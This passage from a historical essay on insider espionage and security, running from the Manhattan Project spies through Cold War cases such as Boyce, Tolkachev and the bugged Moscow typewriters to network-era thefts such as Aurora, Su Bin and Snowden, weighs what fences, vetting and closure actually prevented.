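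| Seborer | Probably recruited through a family friend | Army postings to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | FBI informant in 1954–55; public knowledge from 2019 |
| Koval | GRU agent before he arrived | Army posting and top-secret clearance | Russian state award in 2007 |

All five got in by passing vetting or without being seriously vetted. Most were discovered because someone talked or Soviet clerks made a mistake. The discoveries also came too late to protect the wartime secrets. Investigators identified Fuchs in the same month that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, more than three years after he had left Los Alamos.

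### Whose information mattered most

Historians at Los Alamos rank Fuchs well above the laboratory's other spies. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, judge that his information was almost certainly the most useful, since he played a major part in developing the implosion bomb. Carr adds that very few senior researchers knew as much as Fuchs about both designing a weapon and producing the material for it. Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. Khariton's view is stronger evidence than an American estimate because he had used what Fuchs supplied.

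Hall probably comes second. He sent information on the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos before Fuchs did, and he understood the physics. His reports also gave Moscow an independent check on Fuchs's, which was valuable because the Soviet government suspected its own spies of passing on disinformation.

Carr describes Greenglass's material as "not particularly useful", except for corroborating other reports. Soviet officers seem to have thought the same. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, one of them asked Greenglass for a mathematical formula for the explosive lenses, which he could not supply. Later, when Gold was preparing for his second trip to New Mexico, he offered to see Greenglass again, but his superior told him it was not worth the trouble.

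Seborer's importance is more disputed. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that he had probably known more than the three other Los Alamos spies, and that his knowledge had been crucial to the Soviet bomb. Carr rejects both claims and considers Seborer's information about as valuable as Greenglass's. Seborer would have known the firing circuit well and something about how to assemble the bomb, but nothing about producing plutonium or enriching uranium. Carr thinks compartmentalisation would have greatly hampered any attempt to learn more.

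Carr makes a persuasive case about what Seborer's job required him to know, but it can't establish what he managed to see. A laboratory official confirmed in 1956 that staff could leave safes open while someone with access to the papers kept watch. The Joint Committee believed that Greenglass also picked up information far beyond his duties. Koval's contribution is even harder to assess, although the initiator was an essential part of the bomb and none of the other spies is known for working on it.

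### How much time the spies saved

American estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union range from about one year to ten. The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass, May and the defector Pontecorvo together saved it at least 18 months. Oppenheimer and Groves each thought that Fuchs alone might have saved it a year. William Laurence, who had covered the Manhattan Project for the *New York Times*, put the saving at at least three years and possibly ten. All of these estimates were made within about two years of the Soviet test, without access to Soviet records.

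The bomb that the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 closely followed the American plutonium design. Khariton told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, chose to copy it because they were under pressure to work quickly. Copying also spared them many failed experiments. The historian John Earl Haynes argues in *Manhattan Project Spies* that espionage let the Soviet Union build its bomb with a fraction of the time, money and manpower that the Americans needed.

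The first argument against such a large saving is that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. When Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, his officials did not know where they would get enough of it. A Soviet mission had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which is as much time as Oppenheimer and Groves thought Fuchs had saved. The Soviets found large deposits in eastern Germany in 1946. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. The New York Review of Books notes that mines in Central Asia used prison labour.

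The dates support this argument. Moscow had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by the autumn of 1945 but did not test one for almost four more years. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, but the date slipped as engineers struggled to produce the material for it and had to shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year. They also had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so Fuchs's figures on gaseous diffusion cannot have helped them make the material for the first bomb.

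Stolen papers were also of little use until Soviet leaders believed them. An official British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for months. Germany was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarises Holloway's book on the subject, Soviet leaders still felt no urgency in 1945 before the first American test. The destruction of Hiroshima, which was public knowledge, made the bomb urgent to them.

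Soviet secrecy also slowed the use of the material. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he proposed promising lines of research and made suggestions at seminars. The other physicists then did the work themselves, and some credited him with remarkable intuition.

American forecasts are a poor guide to when the Soviets would have built a bomb without spies. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that in 1946 one group of experts predicted a Soviet bomb in about five years. The actual test came about two years earlier than that, which suggests that espionage saved the Soviets about two years. But Groves wrongly believed that the West controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. A forecast that underestimated the Soviet uranium supply would have given too late a date even if Moscow had had no spies.

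The intelligence seems more likely to have saved the Soviet Union a year or two than five or ten. Soviet physicists could have worked on their own design while the mines and reactors were under construction, so much of the time saved on design would not have brought the test forward. The warning about spontaneous fission is the best argument for a substantial saving. Without it, the physicists might have discovered the problem only after making their own plutonium, and would then have had to develop implosion while the plutonium sat unused. Holloway considers the intelligence very important but thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without it, only more slowly.

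### What isolation achieved

Fuchs's movements provide a rough test of the fence at Los Alamos, because he supplied the same courier, Gold, first from an ordinary city and then from that isolated site. Gold told the FBI that they met at least four times in New York in the first half of 1944 or soon afterwards, and that Fuchs gave him information twice. Then Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, and Gold lost contact with him.

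Yatskov sent Gold to Fuchs's old address in New York. Gold took a Thomas Mann novel with Fuchs's name written inside, so he could pretend to be returning it. When that failed, he went more than once to the home of Fuchs's sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Gold and Fuchs did not meet again until Fuchs visited his sister in early 1945. They met only twice more, in June and September 1945, before Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946.

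Isolation therefore probably kept Moscow out of contact with its best source for several months. Any sudden transfer might have done the same, but from an ordinary city Fuchs could have travelled and written more freely. Isolation did much less to protect the secrets themselves. Hall began to report from Los Alamos while Gold was still looking for Fuchs, and a single meeting in Santa Fe was enough to hand over plans for the bomb. There were far fewer meetings, but this does not show that Moscow received less information overall.

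Hall's case also suggests that the travel rules caused some delay. He had been at Los Alamos for about nine months when he approached the Communist Party while on leave in New York, in the same autumn that the Army relaxed those rules. The rules may have kept him from making contact sooner, but he may also have needed the time to decide, or to learn enough to be useful.

Couriers' work became harder once the bomb was public. Spartacus Educational's *Harry Gold* quotes an October 1945 complaint that security around the atomic sites was "much tougher" than in June and that local people were suspicious of outsiders. Gold had nevertheless met Fuchs in Santa Fe in September and returned with more papers.

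After that meeting Fuchs stayed at Los Alamos for another nine months without seeing Gold, probably more because of two defections than because of the fence. Gouzenko and Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for Soviet intelligence, both defected in 1945, and Moscow protected many of its American networks by shutting them down. In a conversation published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian Richard Rhodes says that Yatskov stopped seeing Gold for about ten months. Robert Lamphere, who had worked on these cases for the FBI, says that the defections shook the Soviet services "to the roots". They seem to have interrupted the courier system at least as effectively as the isolation of Los Alamos had.

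Some of what Moscow missed in those months reached it later. Fuchs learned of the hydrogen bomb ideas of April 1946 while he was out of touch with Gold, and passed them on from Britain in 1948. The break in contact delayed that information by up to two years.

The wartime system appeared to succeed best against Germany and Japan, neither of which penetrated the project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. German physicists knew very little about it. In August 1945 the British were holding several of them, including Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in the German programme, at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic.

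The secrecy rules partly explain that ignorance, but Germany also had less reason to look. It had decided in 1942 not to seriously pursue a bomb, after Heisenberg asked for very little money, and its whole nuclear project employed perhaps 1,000 people. It also lacked the willing insiders that the Soviet Union had. Many of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists were refugees from fascism, while several of the physicists and soldiers who became spies were drawn to Communism.

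Guards should help most against a state without insiders, which would have to get someone past the fence. There is no evidence that Germany or Japan ever tried this at Los Alamos. The guards may have deterred them, or neither country may have known enough about the laboratory to plan an attempt.

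## Cleared insiders, bugged equipment and closed cities, 1946–1999

Los Alamos had admitted Klaus Fuchs on Britain's word. By the time investigators identified him as a spy in 1949, American law no longer allowed this. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bomb programme under a civilian commission and created a legal category, "restricted data", for information about nuclear weapons and the materials in them. Nobody could see restricted data until the FBI had investigated their character, associations and loyalty. News of the Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was still drafting the Act, and helped make the Act's security clauses stricter.

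Such a check would have worked better against some wartime spies than others. An FBI agent who asked about George Koval's schooling would probably have discovered his years in the Soviet Union, but Theodore Hall was a teenager with little history to investigate.

### More clearances than anyone could check

A person's loyalties and debts can change after an investigation, so the Defense Department also required repeat checks, but it could not keep up with them. *Senate Testimony* (1985) reprints a statement by Richard Stilwell, a retired general who had overseen the department's clearances. The department wanted to reinvestigate everyone with a Top Secret clearance every five years, but about 279,000 people were due and it could afford only 40,000 checks a year. New applications were also delayed. By 1985 about four million Americans held clearances, and U.S. News & World Report's *Pentagon's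 Porous Security Shield* (1985) put the backlog of new applications at 280,000. Stilwell added that the great majority of suspended or revoked clearances resulted from what a person's own organisation had noticed, rather than from formal investigations.

Later in 1985 Stilwell chaired the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, set up after four current or former Navy men were arrested for espionage. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), found that the department had no overall policy on searching people who entered or left its sites. The department formally monitored the reliability of only those people with access to nuclear weapons. The military had long forbidden anyone to work alone on a nuclear weapon, and the commission wanted a similar two-person rule wherever people used or stored Top Secret material. It also wanted all bags to be open to search.

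The timing of these proposals matters for judging physical security because many known Cold War thefts took place at sites that had fences and guards but often did not search people leaving.

### Two hundred and nine Americans

The Navy arrests also led the Defense Department to create a research centre on trustworthiness, which has since kept a database of Americans who spied. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), the fourth report in the centre's series, covers 209 people, including some who tried to spy and failed and some who defected or died before trial. Coders took case details mainly from press accounts, biographies and other published works. Herbig groups the people by when they began spying, and the first two groups cover most of the period up to 1999.

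| | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance when they began | 75% | 68% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% |

Most of these spies had already passed the government's main test of trust, the security clearance, and those without one usually depended on someone who had one. Herbig lists 33 people who began spying before 1990 without a clearance. Seventeen of them worked with an accomplice who had access, and six relied on what they remembered from earlier access. Only four stole classified material themselves. One of them, Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a firm that transcribed secret congressional testimony, took home pages he was supposed to tear up.

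These figures do not measure how common insiders were compared with other routes. The study covers only American citizens, so it excludes Soviet burglars and bugged machines. It also leaves out undiscovered spies. Marta Velazquez began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983 but was not publicly identified until 2013.

Fuchs and Hall had volunteered to spy out of conviction during the war, but money was the most common motive in both of Herbig's early groups. A background check that concentrated on Communist associations would have missed many of these people. Few made much money from spying, and 60 per cent of those in the 1980s group whose payments are known received nothing.

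Herbig's figures on what spies handed over suggest that physical security had a better chance of stopping them than it did in the Los Alamos cases. In the first two groups, about three-quarters of the known examples were original documents, photographs or photocopies, and fewer than one in ten involved memory. Guards could have searched for most of this material. Yet surveillance and tips account for about three-fifths of the known methods of detection, and searches at the gate have no category of their own. These figures are only a rough guide because investigators often keep their methods secret.

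The study's closest measure of time to detection is how long each person spied. Herbig finds it heartening that long spying careers became rarer. The decline between the first two groups comes entirely from the larger number of people caught before they passed anything. Among those who did pass something, about 40 per cent in both groups spied for five years or more. The share falls to a quarter for those who began after 1989, but some long-running spies from those years may still be undiscovered.

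The high rate of early arrests in the 1980s was partly due to where volunteers went. About two-fifths of that group began by contacting a foreign embassy, and the FBI watched the embassies most likely to buy secrets. Many were also young servicemen who knew little about spying. Surveillance of embassies seems to have stopped many amateurs without requiring fences around their workplaces.

### Christopher Boyce and the black vault

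The aerospace company TRW built secret intelligence satellites for the CIA in Redondo Beach, California, and handled the coded messages for that work in a room employees called the black vault. Christopher Boyce, a clerk in the vault, testified at his trial that three guard checkpoints protected it, according to a *New York Times* report in the CIA's *Boyce/Lee Case* (1977). Between March 1975 and December 1976 he photographed or removed large numbers of documents, and a childhood friend, Andrew Daulton Lee, sold them to Soviet officers in Mexico City.

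Boyce was a 21-year-old college dropout when TRW hired him in July 1974 at about $140 a week. His father, a former FBI agent, was a friend of the company's security manager. Boyce said in his Senate statement that investigators had spoken to his parents' friends but, as far as he knew, none of his own. His friends could have told them about his drug use and his hostility to the CIA. He had all his clearances by December and was working in the vault five months after he was hired.

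The guards recorded Boyce's arrivals and departures but had no clearance to enter the vault, so they could not see what he did there. He came in at night whenever he liked. He carried documents out in a satchel he also used to fetch alcohol for colleagues, and he said the guards never searched packages or briefcases. He returned one large bundle by hiding it under soil in a plant pot and asking a guard to carry the pot in.

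Boyce thought the vault's special secrecy had made spying easier. Only about eight people had clearance to enter, and they set their own rules. They once had a locksmith change the combination to keep their supervisors out, and the guards warned them when the security manager was coming. Compartmentalisation greatly reduced the number of people who could steal the documents, but also the number who could notice a theft. A two-person rule might have helped, although many of Boyce's colleagues drank with him in the vault and would have been unreliable witnesses.

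A convicted spy has reasons to blame the company, and Boyce's story changed. At his trial he claimed that Lee had blackmailed him, while in 1985 he said the decision to spy was his own. But he had already told the court in 1977 that security at TRW was "a joke", and his 1985 statement adds details that investigators could have checked.

He thought better physical measures would have deterred him. He recommended searching every parcel, installing metal detectors to find cameras, and tagging documents so that they set off an alarm at the exit. He said he would never have tried to take the originals if they had been tagged. He admitted that a professional could get round all of these measures, and that physical security "can only make things tougher".

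He had even more faith in the polygraph, and said that a compulsory test on leaving the job would have deterred him from ever spying. The 1985 commission also thought the polygraph might have prevented some recent cases. But Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow that year, passed two polygraph tests before his arrest in 1994. Passing is therefore weak evidence that someone isn't a spy, though fear of the test may deter nervous people from starting.

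Nobody at TRW caught Boyce. Mexican police arrested Lee outside the Soviet embassy in January 1977 and found film of secret documents on him. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later told CBS that the leak had made the satellites useless because the Soviets could now block them, according to *Boyce's Espionage Delayed SALT, Compromised U.S., Moynihan Says*. He also thought that fear of this had done as much as anything to sink the SALT nuclear arms treaty, which relied on satellites to check compliance. His claim about the treaty is probably too strong, because President Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

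### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained designs for gas centrifuges that Pakistan could use to make bomb material. These machines spin uranium gas at great speed to separate the lighter atoms that reactors and bombs need. Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium, was developing them, and its Dutch plant at Almelo was guarded. In 1972 Khan joined an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam, a subcontractor to the Dutch partner, where security was much looser than at the plant.

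Khan had a limited clearance, but his employer soon let him exceed it. He visited Almelo within days of starting work. In late 1974 he spent just over two weeks there helping to translate secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. By then he had written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help, a few months after India's first nuclear test. His languages and training made him useful, and his managers gave him the documents he needed for the work.

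Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, a photographer, saw secret drawings at Khan's home and reported his suspicions, but the laboratory did not act. The Dutch authorities became suspicious for other reasons and in October 1975 had Khan moved to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan that December and did not return. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to keep watching him. If Lubbers was right, the authorities had detected the spy in time and chose to let him go.

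No court convicted Khan of taking the designs. In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for letters seeking more secret information, which he wrote after he left. An appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons. Better evidence that he took the designs comes from the centrifuges international inspectors later found in Iran and Libya, which came from his supply network and were based on early Urenco models.

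Khan also knew which European companies made the parts, and this knowledge may have been nearly as valuable to Pakistan as the drawings. Like the Soviet Union after 1945, Pakistan still needed years to build the industry the designs required, and it did not openly test a nuclear weapon until 1998. A stronger fence at Almelo would not have helped, because the plant's partners had invited Khan in and the drawings were also in an Amsterdam office.

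### The W88 and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 a man approached the CIA with Chinese government papers, including one dated 1988 that described American nuclear warheads. That document contained accurate secret details of the W88, a compact warhead designed at Los Alamos and carried on the Navy's submarine missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the man, but it was unclear why China would reveal what it knew.

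A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox alleged in 1999 that China had stolen design information on seven warheads, including the W88. In an assessment the same year, US intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained secret information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But they could not tell whether it had obtained any complete designs, and they thought it had also learned from conferences, published material and its own research. The theft of a full W88 blueprint is therefore an allegation, although there is good evidence that some details leaked.

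Who the spy was, if there was one, is even less certain. Investigators at the Department of Energy and the FBI concentrated on Los Alamos and on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who wrote code there for simulating weapons. But the details in the Chinese paper had also gone to other laboratories, military offices and contractors. The FBI widened its search only in 1999, after Lee had lost his job and newspapers had linked him to the case. The government never charged him with passing the W88 information, or any other secret, to China.

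Investigators did prove that Lee had seriously breached the rules by moving large files of weapons code from the laboratory's secure computers to an open network and copying much of the material onto portable tapes. He was indicted on 59 counts in December 1999 and spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information, and the government dropped the rest. The judge apologised to him for the way he had been held. Lee said he had destroyed the missing tapes, and the FBI never found them.

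The guards at Los Alamos had no part in either case. The Chinese paper contained facts that many people at several sites knew. Lee moved his files electronically from the secure system to the open network, where anyone who broke in could have reached them without going near the laboratory. An air gap between the two networks would have blocked that transfer, though he might still have carried a tape across by hand. The case also shows how a hunt for an insider can go wrong, since investigators spent years on one suspect at one laboratory and never established who had leaked the W88 details.

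### The typewriters in the Moscow embassy

The American embassy in Moscow had US Marines on guard and cipher machines to protect its messages, but Soviet intelligence got past both by bugging the typewriters. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *NSA's GUNMAN Project found typewriter implants in U.S. Embassy in Moscow* (2024) says that the KGB began hiding bugs in IBM Selectric typewriters there and at the consulate in Leningrad in 1976, and that the bugs, found in 16 machines, went undetected for eight years.

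A Selectric prints with a metal ball that turns and tilts to bring each letter into place. The bug sensed the movements of the parts that controlled the ball, identified each key the typist pressed, stored the result and transmitted it in short bursts. *Learning from the Enemy*, the NSA's history of the episode, quotes a 1985 CBS report that described antennas relaying the signals to a listening post outside the embassy. The Soviets could read a document before anyone encrypted it, so the quality of the American codes made no difference.

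The KGB probably fitted the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters, before they reached the embassy. The guards had no reason to stop ordinary office equipment that the embassy had ordered.

According to the Crypto Museum, French intelligence found a similar bug in a teleprinter at France's Moscow embassy in January 1983 and warned the Americans. The NSA then replaced about eleven tons of equipment at the US embassy, shipped the old machines home and X-rayed them. It found the first bug in July 1984. CBS quoted an intelligence expert as saying that nobody knew how many secrets had been lost. Sign-out records can sometimes show which documents a spy stole, but the embassy had no record of everything typed on 16 machines over eight years.

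The remedy was partly physical. The NSA guarded the replacement equipment in transit and sealed it so that tampering would show. Everything that enters a secure building needs the same care, starting at the factory, which costs far more than guarding a door.

### The closed cities

The Soviet Union offers the best evidence that closing off a site can work. In 1946 it founded its own bomb laboratory at Sarov, about 400 kilometres east of Moscow, and removed the town from maps. The town had several code names and became known as Arzamas-16. Fences and Interior Ministry troops surrounded all of it, including the homes. In the early years scientists could rarely leave, even for holidays, and relatives needed permission to visit. Similar cities in the Urals made plutonium and enriched uranium.

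These cities also lay inside a closed society. Los Alamos was fenced, but a Soviet courier could buy a train ticket to New Mexico. A foreigner travelling to Sarov would have needed permission, would probably have had a police escort, and would have found few people willing to talk. Nobody has publicly identified a Western spy who worked at Arzamas-16 during the Cold War. That doesn't rule one out as strongly as it may seem to, because Oscar Seborer's spying at Los Alamos stayed unknown to the public for more than seventy years, and the Soviet government would have had good reason to hide a similar case.

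The United States also failed to foresee the first Soviet test, which suggests that Soviet secrecy worked. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union might have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The test took place the following month. The Soviet Union had started its first plutonium production reactor in 1948, in a closed city in the Urals. One reliable report on that reactor would have ruled out the later date.

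Closure explains only part of the mistake. American officials had badly underestimated Soviet uranium supplies. The CIA was two years old and had hardly any agents in the Soviet Union. The forecasters also did not know that Moscow had had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb since 1945, because nobody had yet identified the spies who supplied it. This undetected security failure in the United States made the Soviet programme look slower than it was.

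The Soviet Union could not hide the test itself. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific on 3 September 1949, and President Truman announced the explosion later that month. Over the next decade the cities became visible too. U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear sites from 1957, and satellites followed. In 1958 a CIA analyst worked out much of the electricity network in the Urals, including the supply to the atomic plants, starting from a Soviet magazine's photograph of a control room. Closure concealed the existence and size of the programme for several years, and the details of the designs for much longer, because only people inside could see those details.

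### The engineer who lived near the embassy

Adolf Tolkachev's case tests how well a closed society could protect its secrets without a closed city. He designed radar systems for military aircraft at a secret institute in Moscow and had a top-secret clearance. In Royden (2003), *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, a former CIA officer describes how Tolkachev became one of the agency's most productive agents. Like most of the American spies Herbig studied, he volunteered.

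Soviet counterintelligence delayed Tolkachev by about two years without knowing that he existed. The KGB often sent false volunteers to trap CIA officers, so the CIA did not reply when he first approached an American at a Moscow petrol station in January 1977. His first five approaches failed, and he did not meet a CIA officer until New Year's Day 1979. An American with similar secrets could have telephoned the Soviet embassy, though the FBI might have been listening to the call.

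Once Tolkachev and the CIA were in contact, Soviet censorship and surveillance did very little to stop them. He had sent three letters with messages in invisible ink, and someone, presumably a censor, had opened all three without finding the writing. He met CIA officers more than 20 times between 1979 and the end of the operation. The officers disguised themselves as Russian workers and sometimes left a pop-up dummy in their car seat to fool the KGB men following them.

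His best method was to sign documents out of the institute's library, take them home at lunchtime while his wife and son were out, photograph them with a camera clamped to a chair, and return them in the afternoon. In October and December 1979 he handed over more than 150 rolls of film.

In December 1979 the institute began requiring anyone who borrowed a secret document to hand in their building pass at the library. Nobody could leave the building without a pass, so Tolkachev had to photograph documents in the men's toilet with tiny cameras that held about 100 frames each. By February he had filled four of them. The institute dropped the rule that month because the women who made up most of its staff needed to go shopping at lunchtime, and in June Tolkachev delivered nearly 200 rolls of film.

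This is among the clearest evidence from the period that perimeter security can work against an insider. Assuming only 24 frames a roll, the June delivery contained nearly 5,000 pictures, compared with about 400 under the rule. He had roughly twice as long to take the June pictures, so the rule may have cut his output by more than four-fifths. It cost almost nothing and worked better than all the KGB's street surveillance. It did not stop him, though, and the CIA began to forge a second building pass so that he could leave one at the library and use the other to go out.

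Library records might also have exposed Tolkachev, who had to sign for each document. He warned the CIA that the cards would quickly identify him if the KGB ever suspected a leak, but for years the institute had no reason to check them.

An American insider, Edward Lee Howard, eventually betrayed Tolkachev. Howard had learned of the case while training for a posting to Moscow, and the CIA then dismissed him. The Cipher Brief recounts that he gave Tolkachev's identity to the KGB and later defected. Herbig lists Howard among the spies who relied on memory. The Soviet Union had watchers and informers and opened letters, but it learned of its worst known leak in military aviation from a man who had worked at CIA headquarters. The KGB arrested Tolkachev in 1985, and the Soviet Union executed him the next year.

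### What closure bought, and what it cost

Tolkachev's case is evidence that closed cities made it harder for spies to contact foreign intelligence services. He lived about 400 metres from the American embassy and found his first contact by walking the nearby streets for hours, looking for cars with diplomatic plates. An engineer at Arzamas-16 could not have done that, because he would have needed permission to travel and would have struggled to explain an absence long enough to arrange meetings. At Los Alamos, too, the main effect of isolation was to interrupt contact between spies and the people waiting for their information. A closed city inside a closed country lengthened that interruption from months to years, and may have made it permanent for some people.

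The closed cities placed a heavy burden on the people in and around them. By the 1990s Russia's ten nuclear closed cities had more than 700,000 residents, most of whom had never handled a weapon design. Secrecy also hid mistakes. When a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Urals plutonium complex in 1957, the authorities told the people living downwind almost nothing, and some villages waited more than a year for evacuation. A country could build one such city without becoming a police state, but it would lack much of the protection, which came from controls on travel, speech and foreign contact outside the cities.

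Those controls also turned people against the Soviet state. It had executed Tolkachev's mother-in-law in 1938 and sent his father-in-law to a labour camp, and he told at least one of his CIA officers that this was a key reason he spied. In May 1979, when he had been meeting the CIA for only a few months, the American military estimated that his information had saved it up to five years of research.

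## Theft through networks and administrators, 2000–2025

Adolf Tolkachev needed months to photograph the material in his largest known delivery to the CIA. Once organisations put their files on networked computers, a foreign service could take a hundred times as much without sending anyone near the building.

An intruder on a network does most of the work before copying the first file, and each additional file takes almost no effort. The intruder needs no courier and can work from a country that will not extradite its own hackers, so one who fails usually loses only some time and a few tools. Many of these thefts went unnoticed for months or years.

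### Copying from abroad

Operation Aurora, a series of intrusions into American companies, made this kind of theft widely known. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that an attack from China, detected in mid-December 2009, had led to the theft of the company's intellectual property, and that the same campaign had targeted at least twenty other large companies. According to The Washington Times (2010), the attacks had begun the previous summer, so intruders may have had access to some victims' networks for about half a year. Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property* reported that the intruders were after source code, the text of the programs that these companies sold or ran.

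Google did not disclose how much it had lost. In April 2010 the *New York Times* reported that the losses included software for the system that controlled users' passwords. The intrusion reportedly began when an employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message. From that person's computer, the intruders reached software developers' computers in California over the network, so guards at the building would have seen nothing unusual.

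Google also had evidence that the intruders wanted to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. It believed they had largely failed, because they had got into only two accounts and seen subject lines but no messages. In the following years the company rebuilt its security on the assumption that an intruder might already be inside its network. Under the new system, called BeyondCorp, Google trusts a computer in its own offices no more than one in a café, and it checks both the user and the device whenever someone asks for access.

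The theft of files about the C-17, a large military transport aircraft made by Boeing, is better documented because one of the thieves was prosecuted. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, admitted conspiring with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014. The US government identified them as Chinese military officers, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems*. Su told the officers which companies to target and which files to take, and they did the hacking.

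The hackers could get into Boeing's network but did not know what was worth stealing. The intrusions probably began on or after 14 January 2010. By 21 January one of the officers was sending Su lists of accessible files and asking which ones mattered. Five days later Su returned a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Soviet intelligence had needed Klaus Fuchs inside the fence at Los Alamos, partly because he understood what he saw. Su supplied some of that understanding by email, without needing physical access to Boeing.

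In a document quoted by Softpedia, the hackers claimed to have taken 65 gigabytes of data in 630,000 files and 85,000 folders. An FBI agent warned that they might have exaggerated their success (Paganini, 2014, *Chinese Executive charged of hacking on Boeing and other defense contractors*). Prosecutors, possibly confusing files with folders, later said the hackers had claimed only 85,000 files. The journalist Jim Sciutto writes, in a book excerpted by OODA Loop, that the group had access to Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered the breach.

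According to the hackers' document, the C-17 cost $3.4 billion to develop. Another document indicated that the group had received about $1 million to build a team and infrastructure outside China. Comparing these figures overstates China's savings, because China still had to build factories and engines. But an Air Force official estimated that just seven of the stolen manuals had cost at least $1.5 million to write. According to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, much of the material was not classified or even sensitive by itself, but together it allowed China to reverse-engineer many components.

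Some of the information the group stole had physical protection. Su translated a flight test plan for the F-35 fighter that had taken Lockheed Martin's staff almost 60,000 hours to prepare. A former Lockheed engineer told the court that the company restricted entry to the places where it kept such information and required passwords and confidentiality agreements. But Lockheed also shared the information with partner companies, and investigators could not always tell whose computers a stolen file had come from. Each partner with a copy gave hackers another possible way in, and Lockheed's physical security did not protect those copies.

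Canadian police arrested Su in 2014, and an American judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The two officers stayed in China, where American authorities could not arrest them.

### Edward Snowden in the tunnel

Secure government sites kept their most important files on networks that outsiders could not reach from the internet, but they still needed system administrators to maintain their computers. Administrators often have to move, copy and repair files throughout a network, so their privileges can let them bypass much of the compartmentalisation that restricts everyone else.

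Edward Snowden was a contractor who administered computers for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He worked in Hawaii in the Kunia "tunnel", an underground facility built for assembling aircraft in the Second World War. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he removed more than 1.5 million documents from two classified networks between July 2012 and May 2013. He gave documents to journalists and has denied giving the whole collection to anyone, so this was not a state theft in the usual sense. A spy in the same job could have used the same methods, which the committee described:

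1. He downloaded internal web pages in bulk, using two ordinary programs that the NSA provided for administrators.
2. He used his privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials.
3. He collected the files on his own network drive. A fellow administrator noticed how full it was and asked why, and Snowden gave an explanation related to his work.
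4. He obtained a desktop computer with a hard drive of its own, at a time when the NSA was moving staff to machines without one. This set-up left a gap in the agency's controls, which he used to get the files out.
5. After he changed jobs in March 2013, he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours, because his new one had no such computer.

None of this required advanced skills. Snowden's copying triggered no alarm because his job involved moving many files between servers, which made the network traffic look normal. In his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), he wrote that he carried the data past the guards on tiny memory cards, hidden at various times in a Rubik's Cube, his sock and his cheek. A guard who searched bags for papers would have had little chance of finding a card.

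Vetting failed too. When investigators rechecked Snowden's background in 2011, they did not speak to his former supervisors at the CIA, who had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. In 2012 he took a polygraph test that was inconclusive and then passed a second one.

The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and its report is hostile to him. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics vehemently rejected the committee's conclusions. Much of that dispute concerns his motives and character. The description of his methods rests on forensic work by the NSA, which had little reason to falsely claim that someone had bypassed its security with ordinary tools.

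The committee thought that fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have set an alarm to detect misuse of downloading programs, disabled the ports for removable drives on most computers, and required two people for any transfer to such a drive. Like checks at a building's exit, these measures control what people can take out, but they apply at the computer.

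### Joshua Schulte and the shared passwords

The CIA knew about Snowden's methods and still lost a large part of its hacking tools three years later. Joshua Schulte, a programmer, helped write those tools and administer DevLAN, the isolated network where they were written. He copied material from the network in the spring of 2016, and WikiLeaks began releasing it in March 2017.

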